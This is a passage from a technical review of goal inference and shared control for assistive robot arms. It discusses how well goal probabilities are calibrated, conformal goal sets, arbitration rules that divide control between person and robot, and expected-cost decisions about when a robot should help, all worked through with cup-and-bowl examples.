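| boosted decision trees | 0.056 | 0.022 | 94.4% | 95.0% |

The correction removed about 60% of the error and barely reduced accuracy. Some errors were larger than the averages suggest. When the uncorrected tree model gave a lane change a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, drivers changed lane far more often than that. The test set was also balanced, with many more lane changes than an ordinary stretch of motorway would have. Lane-change probabilities that are right for this set would be too high on the road unless someone adjusted the prior.

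### WoRD and the cost of early confidence

Anschel and Keren's test of WoRD is the most detailed comparison of confident errors in goal recognition. WoRD scores whole paths using a diffusion model, a neural network trained on recorded paths to turn random noise into a realistic path in many small steps. The network takes a goal's position as input, so one network provides a separate path model for each goal.

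For each candidate goal, WoRD generates 50 paths and pulls them towards the positions observed so far. If a path to that goal can pass close to those positions, the goal gets a high likelihood, and if the path would need an unnatural detour, it fits worse. For one path, the likelihood is

P(observed positions | path) ∝ exp(−½ × sum of squared distances)

with distances measured in units of the sensor noise. WoRD averages this over the paths for each goal and applies Bayes' rule. When a new observation arrives, it partly scrambles the previous paths and repairs them, which takes about 7 to 12 milliseconds in all.

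Two details could affect WoRD's calibration. Bayes' rule requires paths drawn without using the observations, but WoRD has already adjusted its paths to fit them, which makes every goal look better than it should. The paper's pseudocode also omits the ½ from the formula. If the program does the same, it squares the odds between any two paths, so odds of 6 to 1 become 36 to 1.

Anschel and Keren used five domains. Three were simulated: one with three goals, one with four, and a harder one with four goals and several obstacles, where paths stay ambiguous for longer. The others were recordings of vehicles at three roundabouts and pedestrians at four intersections, and the test location was always one that the model had not seen in training. There were five rival methods:

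- a rule based on distance and heading
- a Kalman filter for each goal, with a hand-written model of motion
- a particle filter, which replaces the Kalman filter's single bell curve with many samples
- a neural-network classifier trained to name the goal
- a version of WoRD's own diffusion model that generates paths first and compares them with the observations afterwards.

The table gives the paper's four measures for the roundabouts. "Worst tenth" is the average probability of the true goal in the 10% of moments where it was lowest. "Confident and wrong" means a wrong goal had a probability of at least 0.92.

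| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Worst tenth | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance and heading | 32.8% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 44.6% |
| Kalman filters | 53.1% | 0.42 | 0.06 | 29.8% |
| particle filter | 62.7% | 0.31 | 0.14 | 24.7% |
| classifier | 63.4% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 48.4% |
| diffusion, compared afterwards | 64.9% | 0.27 | 0.18 | 22.4% |
| WoRD | 71.3% | 0.22 | 0.34 | 14.1% |

Vehicles on a roundabout follow the same arc until they leave it, so for most of the recording nobody could know the exit, yet the classifier was often confident in one. The result was similar for pedestrians. The classifier's accuracy was 57.1% and its confident-and-wrong rate was 51.2%, compared with 65.7% and 17.0% for WoRD. In the simulation with three goals, where paths separate early, the classifier was more accurate than WoRD (88.4% against 84.6%), but its confident-and-wrong rate was still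 higher (24.7% against 4.6%). With four goals the two were about equally accurate, and in the harder version WoRD was more accurate (78.2% against 67.8%).

The classifier's reported confident-and-wrong rates can't be shares of all moments, as the paper defines them. In the three-goal simulation, the reported rate is 24.7%, but the classifier's leading goal was right 88.4% of the time, so it can't have been confidently wrong more than 11.6% of the time. The Brier score also rules out 24.7%. Each such error scores at least 1.69, so the average would be at least 0.42, but the reported average is 0.12. Perhaps the rates are shares of the wrong answers only. The classifier would then have been confidently wrong in about 3% of all moments in the three-goal simulation and 18% on the roundabouts, compared with less than 1% and 4% for WoRD. WoRD would still be confidently wrong much less often, but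 the absolute rates are uncertain.

Anschel and Keren attribute the classifier's overconfidence to its training, which rewards it for putting all the probability on the recorded goal. This explanation seems incomplete. If half of the vehicles on an arc take each of two exits, the training rule they used (cross-entropy) gives the best score to a classifier that assigns each exit a probability of 0.5. Too little training data, or roundabouts unlike those in training, could explain the overconfidence better.

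They also tested what happens when the list of goals is wrong, but only in a small simulated world with two goals. Adding six irrelevant goals to the list lowered WoRD's accuracy from 93% to 75%, and the average probability it gave its leading goal fell from 0.91 to 0.60. They consider it a strength that accuracy and confidence fell together, but WoRD was underconfident by 15 points with the longer list.

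In the other test they removed the true goal and left three wrong ones, over 200 runs.

| Method | Average probability of the leading goal | Runs in which it reached 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| WoRD | 0.80 | 3% |
| particle filter | 0.82 | 38% |
| distance and heading | 0.98 | 95% |
| Kalman filters | 1.00 | 100% |

The classifier could not be included in this test because it can output only the goals it was trained on. WoRD improves on the Kalman filters by avoiding near-certainty. But its average probability of 0.80 for a goal that is always wrong would mislead any assistant with a threshold below 0.9, so WoRD would also need a separate measure of fit.

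WoRD's results don't transfer directly to action probabilities, because WoRD doesn't use the person's inputs. This could be a handicap with a shared robot arm, since the arm's path partly reflects the robot's own movements, while the joystick shows what the person is trying to do. WoRD's treatment of time does carry over. It treats successive positions as dependent, because they lie on the same path, and only the sensor noise as independent. A policy-based model could likewise give one probability to a whole joystick push, including how long it lasts, and so avoid counting the push five times.

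### The missing test

No published study seems to have measured the calibration of a policy-based model on real people's goals. Kılınç and colleagues studied real drivers, but their system predicts manoeuvres from speeds and the gaps between vehicles, without a policy for each goal. Anschel and Keren call their posterior calibrated, and their Brier scores on real traffic are some evidence for this, but they give no reliability table.

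*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) infers goals from a user's inputs with a Boltzmann model, then corrects the probabilities with isotonic regression. The model's settings came from 1,968 cursor trajectories with known goals. Such a correction should work for similar data, but confirming this requires a test on new people.

That test would need recordings of people with known goals, none of whom had supplied data for the policies or the correction. It should have a separate table for each stage of the movement. It would also have to count trials rather than samples, because samples within a trial are not independent. If a row of the table contains 100 trials, a frequency near 80% has a standard error of four percentage points. A thousand samples from ten trials would give a much less certain figure.

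### Sets of goals with guaranteed coverage

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of goals, such as "cup" or "cup or bowl", that is guaranteed to contain the true goal in at least a chosen share of cases, say 90%, even if the machine's probabilities are poor. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard method. The designer collects trials with known goals that were not used in training, and gives each trial a score that is high when the machine did badly, such as one minus the probability the machine gave the true goal. The designer then uses these scores to set a threshold, and for a new person the set includes every goal whose score does not exceed it.

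Suppose there are 19 such trials. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every goal with a probability of at least 0.2. After one "left", the cup has a probability of 0.86 and the bowl 0.14, so the set contains only the cup. After one "left" and one "right", each has a probability of 0.5, so the set contains both.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new trial comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. This holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities lead to larger sets, which are less useful. Hullman and colleagues also point out that, unlike a calibrated probability, a set doesn't indicate which of its members is more likely.

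The guarantee is weaker for new users because it holds only on average, and only for people like those in the calibration trials. For example, average coverage of 90% could mean 95% for nine people in ten and 45% for the tenth, who has a tremor. If all the trials came from one steady operator, the guarantee wouldn't apply to anyone else. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that actual coverage also varies by chance from one set of calibration trials to the next. By the standard formula for independent trials, coverage with a nominal level of 90% typically varies by about 6 percentage points with 20 trials and 1.5 with 400.

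Another problem is that a machine that helps someone steer will compute a new set of possible goals many times during one movement. If each set has a 10% chance of missing the true goal, the chance that at least one of ten sets misses it could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, solve this by treating a whole task as one trial and scoring it by the step at which the true intention had the lowest confidence. A threshold that keeps the true intention in the set at that step also keeps it in at every other step. *CPNav* (2026) uses the same method for a robot that searches for objects. The method produces larger sets, because one difficult moment determines a trial's score.

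Assistance also makes calibration harder because it changes the behaviour being predicted. Once the arm starts moving towards the cup by itself, the person may stop pushing or push back, and the calibration trials may include neither response. Lidard and colleagues therefore calibrate on sequences in which the robot has acted correctly so far and asks the person whenever the remaining options call for different actions. The guarantee no longer applies after a wrong action, so they count the whole sequence as a failure. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) recomputes its sets for each new robot plan by simulating how people would respond. It criticises methods that adapt during use for needing a long warm-up, but its sets depend on how well the simulated people resemble real ones.

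In one of the simulations by Lidard and colleagues, a robot car had to guess which of five narrow hallways another car would take. With target coverage of 85%, it succeeded in 86% of tasks and asked for help in 27%. A standard conformal method succeeded in 87% but asked for help in 58%, and a robot that never asked succeeded in 59%. Much of the reduction in requests for help comes from adjusting how sharp the probabilities are as well as the threshold. Each calibration set had 400 scenarios, and collecting one with a physical robot took about eight hours, which is a long time for the new owner of an assistive arm to spend on calibration.

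A conformal set can't include a goal that is missing from the list. When only the cup and the bowl are listed, a set with the threshold of 0.2 also can't be empty, because the more probable goal always has a probability of at least 0.5. A score that measures absolute fit, such as the chi-square in the plate example, would allow an empty set, which the machine could treat as a sign of an unknown goal.

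### Arranging the objects

A designer can also make the inference easier by moving the cup and the bowl. In *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026) search for layouts in which a robot can reliably infer which object a person is steering towards.

They assume that the person steers straight at the goal, with Gaussian noise, and that the robot scores goals by path cost with a Boltzmann model. For each rival goal, the log odds in favour of the true goal are then roughly Gaussian, with a mean m and a variance v that depend on the layout. The rival comes out ahead when the log odds fall below zero. To keep the total chance of this below α with M objects, they divide α equally among the M − 1 rivals and require that

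m − z√v > 0

where z is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian exceeds with probability α/(M − 1). The left side is the *slack*, and the search looks for the layout in which the smallest slack for any pair of goals is as large as possible.

Suppose m is 3 and √v is 1.5 for every pair, and α is 5%. With two objects, z is 1.64, so the slack is 0.5 and the guarantee holds. With eight objects, z rises to 2.45 and the slack falls to −0.7, so the guarantee no longer holds.

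The guarantee covers which goal ranks first, not the probability the robot assigns to it. Both m and √v are proportional to β, so β doesn't affect whether the slack is positive. A robot could satisfy the condition and still be badly overconfident. The result also assumes that the person has one fixed goal from a known list.

Tung and colleagues tested the layouts in six simulated scenes, with simulated users who steered exactly as the theory assumes. They compared the best layout from the search with 30 random ones. With two to five objects, the inferred goal was right in 88% to 100% of cases for random layouts and in 100% for the best layouts. The results for eight objects are unclear, because the paper's table gives an improvement from 25% to 54% and its text gives one from 67% to 97%. The slack in that scene was −0.99, so the guarantee did not apply.

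The paper also demonstrates the system on a real robot, in tasks such as making tea. People tend to keep similar things together, such as different kinds of tea bags, and this arrangement makes their goals hardest to tell apart. The optimised layouts separate similar items, which some users may find inconvenient. Tung and colleagues have not yet run user studies to show how much this matters.

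## How much should an assistant help at a given confidence?

In shared control, an *arbitration* rule divides control between the person and the machine. If a robot arm's posterior for the cup is 0.86, a good rule should set how hard the arm pulls towards it based on that confidence, how much the pull would help the person, and how much trouble a wrong pull would cause.

### Blending two commands

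The usual rule is a weighted average:

movement = (1 − r) × person's command + r × robot's command

The robot's share, r, runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (full control by the robot). Dragan and Srinivasa show that this formula covers many earlier systems. If a robot takes over once its hand is close to an object, r jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. If a force field pushes the arm away from obstacles, r is constant.

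Suppose, as before, that the cup and the bowl are 12 cm apart and each is 10 cm from the arm. The cup is then 37 degrees to the left of straight ahead. A person pushes straight ahead while the robot heads for the cup at the same speed. With r = 0.2 the arm veers 7 degrees to the left, and with r = 0.8 it veers 30 degrees. If the person wants the cup, the robot does most of the steering with r = 0.8. If they want the plate, they have to push right to stay on course, and with r = 0.8 even a full push to the right can't cancel the robot's sideways pull.

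This is why Dragan and Srinivasa make r depend on the robot's confidence. In their distance-based measure, confidence is zero beyond some distance D from the predicted goal and rises steadily to 1 at the goal. They call a rule *timid* if r stays small even at high confidence, and *aggressive* if r is large even at low confidence.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested aggressive and timid help on eight people, who used their own arm movements to steer a robot towards the farther of two objects. *Assistive Teleoperation* reports that people preferred aggressive help on tasks that were very hard to do alone, and timid help when the robot had the wrong goal. On easy tasks opinions were mixed, because some people valued the time saved and others wanted to stay in control. In their later paper, Dragan and Srinivasa add that the blend should also depend on the user.

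They also prove that blending can't trap the arm in one place whatever the person does, unless the robot always exactly cancels the person's command. This guarantees that the person can move the arm, but not that they can move it towards their goal, as the plate example shows.

### Sharing control according to fit

Zurek and colleagues base the split on β̂, their estimate of how well the best goal explains the person's path:

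person's share = min(1, 1/β̂)

With a β̂ of 5, as for the cup in the earlier calculation, the person keeps 20% of the control. With a β̂ of 2 they keep half, and at 1 or below they keep all of it.

The rule does not depend on how far the best goal is ahead. Suppose a spoon lies beside the cup, and the path so far gives both a β̂ of 5. The posterior is split evenly between them, but the robot still takes 80% of the control and heads for whichever object it happens to rank first. Multiplying the robot's share by the margin between the top two goals would prevent this, because the robot would then need both a good fit and a clear lead to take much control.

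The rule also doesn't carry over directly to action probabilities. When someone acts just as a policy predicts, the policy's refitted β is close to 1, so the formula would give that person no help. A policy-based version would have to treat β = 1 as a good fit and reduce the robot's share as β falls below 1.

Zurek and colleagues tested their rule on 11 people, aged 20 to 30 and mostly with a technical background, who steered a simulated seven-joint arm with a keyboard. In one task, the goal was on the robot's list of possible goals. In another, people moved to a goal that wasn't on the list, and in the third they poured from a cup, which the robot had not learned to do. Before each task, people saw the path to follow. *Error* was the sum of squared differences between that path and the one they produced, and *effort* was the number of keys they pressed. The study compared the new rule with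 no assistance and with ordinary blending, in which the robot's share of control depended on its distance from the predicted goal.

| Task | Result of sharing control according to β̂ |
|---|---|
| known goal | less effort and error than with no assistance, about the same as with ordinary blending |
| unknown goal and pouring | less effort and error than with ordinary blending, about the same as with no assistance |
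| unknown goal, after five demonstrations | less effort than with no assistance, but no less error |
| pouring, after five demonstrations | less effort and smoother movement than with no assistance |

On the unknown tasks, the rule prevented harm but gave no help until people had taught the robot the task. This matches the questionnaires, in which people rated every method poorly on those tasks except the new one after the demonstrations. Smoothness was a misleading measure on the pouring task. Ordinary blending produced the smoothest movement there, apparently because the robot guided people smoothly to the wrong place, where they couldn't pour.

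The study had only eleven participants, who used a keyboard, and a joystick and a real arm would be harder to control. The study also can't show that β̂ is a better signal than a posterior when people are at the controls, because the method it was compared with used distance. Zurek and colleagues had ruled out posterior-based blending after the simulated test in which the posterior for a wrong goal went to 1.

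### Helping before the goal is clear

All the rules so far choose one goal and then decide how much to help the person towards it. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues argue that this help often comes too late, since in a cluttered scene the goal may be unclear until the person has almost reached it. They add that averaging the person's command with the robot's can cause a collision even when each command is safe on its own, as when the person steers left around a box and the robot steers right.

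Their alternative is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

expected cost of action a = Σ P(g) × Q(a, g)

Q(a, g) is the lowest total cost of reaching goal g when the first action is a. Suppose the robot can move the arm 1 cm, and the cost is the remaining distance to the goal. The table shows this distance in centimetres.

| Move | To the cup | To the bowl | Expected, if the cup has 50% | Expected, if the cup has 86% |
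|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| towards the cup | 9.00 | 9.77 | 9.38 | 9.11 |
| straight ahead | 9.22 | 9.22 | 9.22 | 9.22 |
| towards the bowl | 9.77 | 9.00 | 9.38 | 9.66 |

Even when the robot has no idea which object the person wants, it can save them 0.78 cm by moving straight ahead. Of these moves, heading for the cup is best once the probability that the person wants the cup passes about 71%.

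An exact solution would also have to account for what the robot will learn from the person's later inputs, which takes too much computation for a real arm. Javdani and colleagues instead assume that the robot will learn the goal immediately after the current step. This shortcut, called *hindsight optimisation*, makes the calculation fast enough to repeat 50 times a second. However, the assumption means that the robot never acts in order to find out more about the goal. They consider this acceptable here because the person keeps supplying evidence by steering.

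The probabilities P(g) must be computed from the person's inputs, not the arm's position. When a person steers alone, the arm's starting and current positions can be enough to infer the goal, but an assisting robot also moves the arm. If the person lets go of the joystick and the robot moves the arm 4 cm towards the cup, a formula based on distance, with β = 1 per centimetre, would multiply the odds for the cup by about 39 even though the person did nothing. Javdani and colleagues avoid this feedback by multiplying only the probabilities of the person's own inputs under each goal's policy. This is a strong reason to use action probabilities in shared control.

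Two experiments compared the new method with ordinary blending. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a glass. The participants were faster with the new method and used the joystick less, but they felt less in control and tended to prefer blending, although that preference was not statistically significant. One admitted being a little faster but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

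In the second, harder experiment, people used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick could control only two of the robot arm's six directions of movement at a time. The analysis covers 22 people. Blending took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping, and helped for only 31% of the time. By the time it started, people had already turned the fork to point downwards, which was the most tedious part. The robot could have done this without knowing the goal, because every bite required it. People succeeded more often and finished sooner with the expected-cost method than with blending, and they ranked it higher. Blending did no better than unaided control on success or time.

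In this experiment, however, the blending method measured confidence by the fork's distance to the nearest target, so confidence could not be high until the fork was close to the food. A threshold on a posterior might have been reached much earlier, so the delay of 29.4 seconds isn't evidence against posteriors.

### When the expected cost leaves out the true goal

The expected cost covers only the goals on the list. Suppose the person wants a spoon 10 cm behind the arm, and the robot knows only about the cup and the bowl. By the calculation above, moving straight ahead saves 0.78 cm on average, but for this person it adds a centimetre. A method that waits for confidence would do nothing at first, whereas this one starts moving the arm the wrong way before the person has touched the joystick. Zurek and colleagues therefore name planning in expectation among the approaches that interfere with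 unlisted goals.

The plate is straight ahead, so the first moves toward it happen to be correct. After the person gives a couple of left commands, though, the posterior probability that the cup is the goal reaches 0.97, and the robot turns left.

A milder version of the problem occurred in the feeding experiment. The camera sometimes got a bite's location slightly wrong, so the list included the right bite but not its exact location. When people tried to correct the fork's position, the robot kept moving it back.

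*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* tests ordinary blending when the person's goal is missing from the robot's list of possible goals. Eighteen people had to grasp an object behind two others, and one version of the robot had only the two in front on its list. People took longer and pushed the joystick harder with this robot's help than without any. They rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 for unaided control, and nobody preferred this version. One person said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" The robot's share of control never exceeded 0.8, and the paper says people could complete the task only because of this limit.

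### Confidence signals in recent systems

Systems from 2025 and 2026 use several signals to set the robot's share. One is the margin between the probabilities of the top two goals. Another is the normalised entropy, which is the posterior's entropy divided by its maximum for that number of goals, so it runs from 0 to 1. In the running example, setting the share equal to the margin gives a different result from setting it to one minus the normalised entropy, even though the evidence is the same.

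| Inputs | Posterior, cup | Share from margin | Share from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| left, left | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

With more goals, entropy and the margin can give very different results. If two of six goals have a probability of one half each, the margin is zero, but the entropy is only 39% of its maximum, so the robot's share is 0.61. Entropy falls as the robot rules out goals, even if it can't choose between the ones that are left, which is what the margin measures. A large share is reasonable in this case only if some action serves both remaining goals.

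Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the margin in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*. Their robot learns one policy per goal from demonstrations, and a goal's likelihood rises as the person's commands get closer to the actions that goal's policy would take. Part of the similarity score uses only the latest command, so that it responds quickly, and part uses the last six, so that it stays stable. The robot's own command is an average of the policies' actions, weighted by each goal's posterior probability.

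Twelve people used the system to grasp stationery, keeping to one goal, switching once, or going back and forth. Ordinary blending with this signal saved time compared with no assistance. But it did not bring the robot's commands closer to the person's, and when people went back and forth, the commands differed more than without assistance. Chen and colleagues attribute this to people not knowing what the robot had inferred, and report better results when the arm signalled its inference through changes in resistance. The inference method may also contribute to the problem, because it has no step for forgetting old evidence. New evidence must therefore cancel the evidence for the old goal before the robot can follow the new one, as when four rights are needed to cancel four lefts in the running example.

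*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* uses normalised entropy to balance the person's command against the likely goals. A planner looks for a movement that keeps the arm close to both the commanded position and the goals, weighting the command by the entropy and the goals by one minus the entropy. Because the planner minimises squared distances, it draws the arm towards the average position of the goals, weighted by their probabilities. If the cup and the bowl are equally likely, that average is the empty spot halfway between them, which is a suitable target early in the movement but not at the end, whichever object the person wants.

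Twenty people used a joystick to steer a real robot arm and take items out of a bin, while the system inferred their goal from the joystick and their gaze. Retrieving an item took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 for two earlier methods, and the arm travelled a shorter distance. The system reached 90% confidence in a goal after 2.6 seconds on average. The experiment doesn't show that these large improvements came from using entropy to measure confidence, because no version of the new system used a different measure and the earlier methods differed in other ways. The faster one knew the goal in advance and left the person in full control until the arm was close, the slower one weighted the goals by distance, and neither inferred anything from gaze. In questionnaires, people rated the new system and the faster earlier method about equally.

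A third signal is the agreement between the person's current command and the direction of each goal. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* computes, for each object its camera finds,

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × exp(−distance)

where agreement is 1 for a full push straight towards the object and −1 for one straight away from it. There is no memory of earlier inputs, so the robot can follow a change of mind at once. But proximity can outweigh what the person is doing. Suppose the arm is touching the cup and the person steers directly away from it towards a distant bowl. The cup scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the bowl barely more than 0.3, so the robot pulls back towards the cup. How distant the bowl has to be depends on the unit of distance, a problem that this formula shares with β̂.

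The same 18 people tested this system on three tasks. When they moved two objects onto pedestals, they finished sooner than without help but took about 10% longer than with a version that was given all the object locations in advance. When the goal was the object behind the other two, the system did much better than the version with the incomplete list, because its camera could find the object missing from that list. Three of the 18 still preferred unaided control in every task.

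*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* combines agreement with a particle filter whose samples are guesses at the goal. A language model proposes the guesses, such as "open the oven", and replaces them as the situation changes. The weight of each guess depends on the angle between the person's command and the action the robot would take for that goal. No weight can exceed 0.95, so the robot can still switch to another goal. The robot helps only when a weight passes 0.8, and then its share of control is just 0.1.

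The system also has a simple test of absolute fit. If the person's command points more than 90 degrees away from the robot's action for every proposed goal, the robot doesn't help. This would protect the person who wants the spoon behind the arm, but not the one who wants the plate, because that person is steering only 37 degrees away from the cup and the bowl.

In a study of 12 people, the system succeeded more often and took less time than two other recent systems on tasks for which it had suitable skills. Success rates and total times were similar to those with unaided control, but people spent less of that time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred the system. An assistant with a share of 0.1 can't do much harm when the inferred goal is wrong, and even this little help seems to have been worthwhile.

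*GUIDER* tests goal inference without giving any help. On recordings of one operator, it took 3.7 seconds on average to reach a confident prediction, which left 49.6 seconds before the operator's first grasp. That is plenty of time to help, but a recording can't show how the operator would have reacted if the arm had started to move by itself.

### When help is worth the risk

None of these studies derives the robot's share from the consequences of being right or wrong. A simple rule does so. Suppose correct help saves the person B seconds, wrong help costs them H seconds, and p is the probability that the robot has the right goal. Helping is better than not helping if

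p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as p > H/(B + H).

If correct help saves 4 seconds and wrong help wastes 12, the threshold for helping is 12/16, or 0.75. After one "left", the posterior for the cup is 0.86, and helping should save 0.86 × 4 − 0.14 × 12, or about 1.7 seconds on average.

A miscalibrated probability can make the machine help when it should wait. In the earlier calibration example, people's β is half what the machine assumes, and a goal with a stated probability of 0.86 is right only 71% of the time. The machine still helps after one "left", and the average result is 0.71 × 4 − 0.29 × 12, a loss of about 0.6 seconds, even though it ranks the goals correctly. A calibrated machine would wait for a second "left", which brings the true probability to 0.86.

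Some calibration errors don't change the decision. After two lefts the stated probability is 0.97 and the true one is 0.86, and both are above the threshold. A designer could also leave the probabilities as they are and raise the threshold, but each raised threshold works for only one ratio of benefit to harm. In this example the stated odds are the square of the true odds, so a stated 0.90 corresponds to a true 0.75. If the cup is full and a wrong move would take 76 seconds to mop up, the threshold is 0.95 for true probabilities and 0.997 for stated ones. Because B and H change from task to task and even within one movement, correcting the probabilities once is easier than finding a new threshold for every case.

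The rule also accounts for people's preference for aggressive help on hard tasks. When a task is hard to do alone, B is large and the threshold is low.

So far the robot either helps or doesn't, and if both the benefit and the harm are proportional to its share r, one of those extremes is always best. Blending makes sense if the harm grows faster than the share. This is plausible, since people can easily override a weak pull but have to fight a strong one. Suppose correct help saves rB and wrong help costs r²H. The expected saving is

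p r B − (1 − p) r² H

and setting its derivative to zero gives r = pB / (2(1 − p)H), or 1 if that is smaller. With the same B and H, the best share is 0.17 at p = 0.5, 0.41 at p = 0.71, and 1 at p = 0.86. Here too, overconfidence is costly. The machine that states 0.86 when the truth is 0.71 takes full control and loses the person 0.6 seconds on average, whereas a share of 0.41 would have saved them 0.6.

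When deciding whether to help, the robot has to allow for the possibility that the person's goal isn't on its list. Take the person who wants the plate, which isn't listed. If the robot considers only the known goals, the cup has a probability of 0.97 after ten inputs, and helping is expected to save 3.6 seconds. If the list also includes an "unknown goal", which is fitted to the person's habits and starts with a probability of 10%, the cup's probability is only 0.24. Helping is then expected to add 8.2 seconds, so the robot leaves the person in control.

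Even when confidence passes the threshold, the robot may do better to wait for one more input. After one "left", helping immediately saves 1.7 seconds on average. Suppose waiting reduces the benefit of correct help from 4 seconds to 3.5. The next input will be another "left" with probability 0.53, which makes helping much safer, or a "right" with probability 0.17, in which case the robot can refrain from helping. Averaged over the three possible inputs, waiting saves 2.0 seconds, so it is the better choice. While it waits, the robot can move straight ahead, which helps with either object.

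Measuring B and H in seconds is convenient, but it leaves out how people feel about giving up control. In the grasping experiment by Javdani and colleagues, people tended to prefer the slower method. For someone who dislikes an arm that moves by itself, B can be negative even when the robot has inferred the right goal, and then no level of confidence justifies helping.

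## What changes when the machine is a partner that also acts?

The cup and bowl policies describe a person who steers as if nobody were watching or helping. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) calls this model of the person "solipsistic". Most goal inference relies on it, and it suits a machine that only observes. It becomes inaccurate once the machine also acts, because the person then reacts to the machine, the machine can act in ways that lead the person to reveal their goal, and the person may choose actions to inform the machine.

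### Help that changes the evidence

An assistant can easily mistake its own behaviour for evidence of the person's goal. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, model the person as planning for both partners, so each goal gives a probability to the assistant's actions as well as the person's. An outside observer should multiply the two probabilities. But if an assistant that has stood still so far does this, it will favour goals for which the person needs no help, since those would explain its inaction. The assistant's actions don't belong in the likelihood because they come from its own decision rule. Javdani and colleagues' method also leaves them out.

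Leaving out the machine's actions isn't enough, because they also influence the person's. The probability that the policy gives to an input has to depend on what the machine is doing at the time. Once the robot has begun to pull the arm towards the cup, a person who wants the cup doesn't have to push as much, while one who wants the bowl sometimes goes along with the pull, perhaps thinking that the robot is avoiding an obstacle.

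| Input during the pull | Probability, cup | Probability, bowl | Effect on the odds for the cup | Effect under the original policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.4 | 0.3 | × 1.33 | × 6 |
| straight | 0.5 | 0.3 | × 1.67 | × 1 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.4 | ÷ 4 | ÷ 6 |

Suppose a person who wants the bowl enters "left" by mistake. The posterior for the cup rises to 0.86, the robot starts to pull, and the person goes along with it, entering "left" twice more. The odds for the cup are now 216 to 1 under the original policies, but about 11 to 1 under the policies that allow for the pull. Most of the additional confidence comes from the robot's own pull, which the robot wrongly treats as the person's choice.

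Inference under the original policies can also miss evidence. If the person goes straight three times during the pull, the odds stay the same under those policies but rise to 4.6 to 1 under the new ones, because someone who wanted the bowl would probably have resisted by then.

To learn such policies, a designer needs recordings of people working with the machine. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recorded people building houses in Minecraft, both alone and with an experienced helper, and trained one imitation model on each kind of recording. They tested both models on the actions of people with a helper. The average surprise was 2.15 for the model trained on people working alone and 2.06 for the model trained on people with a helper. The gap is small and comes from only 18 sessions with five people. A model trained on all the sessions did better than either, at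 1.99, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more here than whether a helper was present. Recordings also go out of date when the assistant changes, because people will react differently to the new one.

### Acting to find out the goal

A machine that takes part in the interaction can draw out evidence of a person's goal instead of waiting for it. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) steers the interaction towards "critical decision points", states where people with different goals would do different things next.

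Their method gives each goal several policies, since people can make the same omelette in different orders. The likelihood of an action is the average over the n policies for that goal:

P(a | s, g) = (1/n) Σ πᵢ(a | s, g)

Suppose half of the people who want the cup follow the usual policy and half have the earlier habit of going straight first (0.1 for left, 0.8 for straight and 0.1 for right). Their average policy is then 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1. If the average policy for the bowl is the mirror image, one "left" multiplies the odds of the cup over the bowl by 3.5 instead of 6.

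The formula gives the policies equal weight at every step, so it doesn't use a person's earlier actions to infer their habit, as Laidlaw and Dragan's method does. It gives three straights in a row a likelihood of 0.55³, or 0.17. Averaging the likelihood of the whole sequence across policies gives 0.27, which is correct if each person sticks to one policy.

Ghose and colleagues find the decision points by comparing the average policies of every pair of goals in a given state and adding up the differences. A planner then looks several moves ahead and weighs this total against progress on the task. As printed, the general formula minimises this total, which would steer the robot away from informative states. The versions in the experiments use other quantities that it makes sense to minimise, such as the distance to the nearest decision point.

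A more standard way to value a state is by the *expected information* from the person's next action, which is the current entropy minus the average entropy after that action. Suppose the cup and the bowl are equally probable goals, so the entropy is 1 bit. The robot can leave the arm where it is or first move it 4 cm straight ahead. After that move, the cup is further to the side, and someone who wants it goes left, straight or right with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The probabilities for someone who wants the bowl are again the mirror image.

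| Position | Chance of a left or right | Entropy after a left or right | Average entropy after one input | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.29 bits |
| 4 cm ahead | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.58 bits |

Moving ahead doubles the information from one input but lengthens the path to either object from 10 cm to 11.2 cm. If correct help saves 4 seconds and wrong help loses 12, as before, acting on one input saves an average of 1.2 seconds at the start and 2.6 seconds from the new position. The detour is worthwhile if the extra 1.2 cm takes less than the 1.4 seconds gained.

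Unlike expected information, the sum of differences ignores how probable each goal is, so a state can score highly for separating two goals that the robot has practically ruled out. Ghose and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a robot that relies on its current probabilities may explore in the wrong places if those probabilities are wrong.

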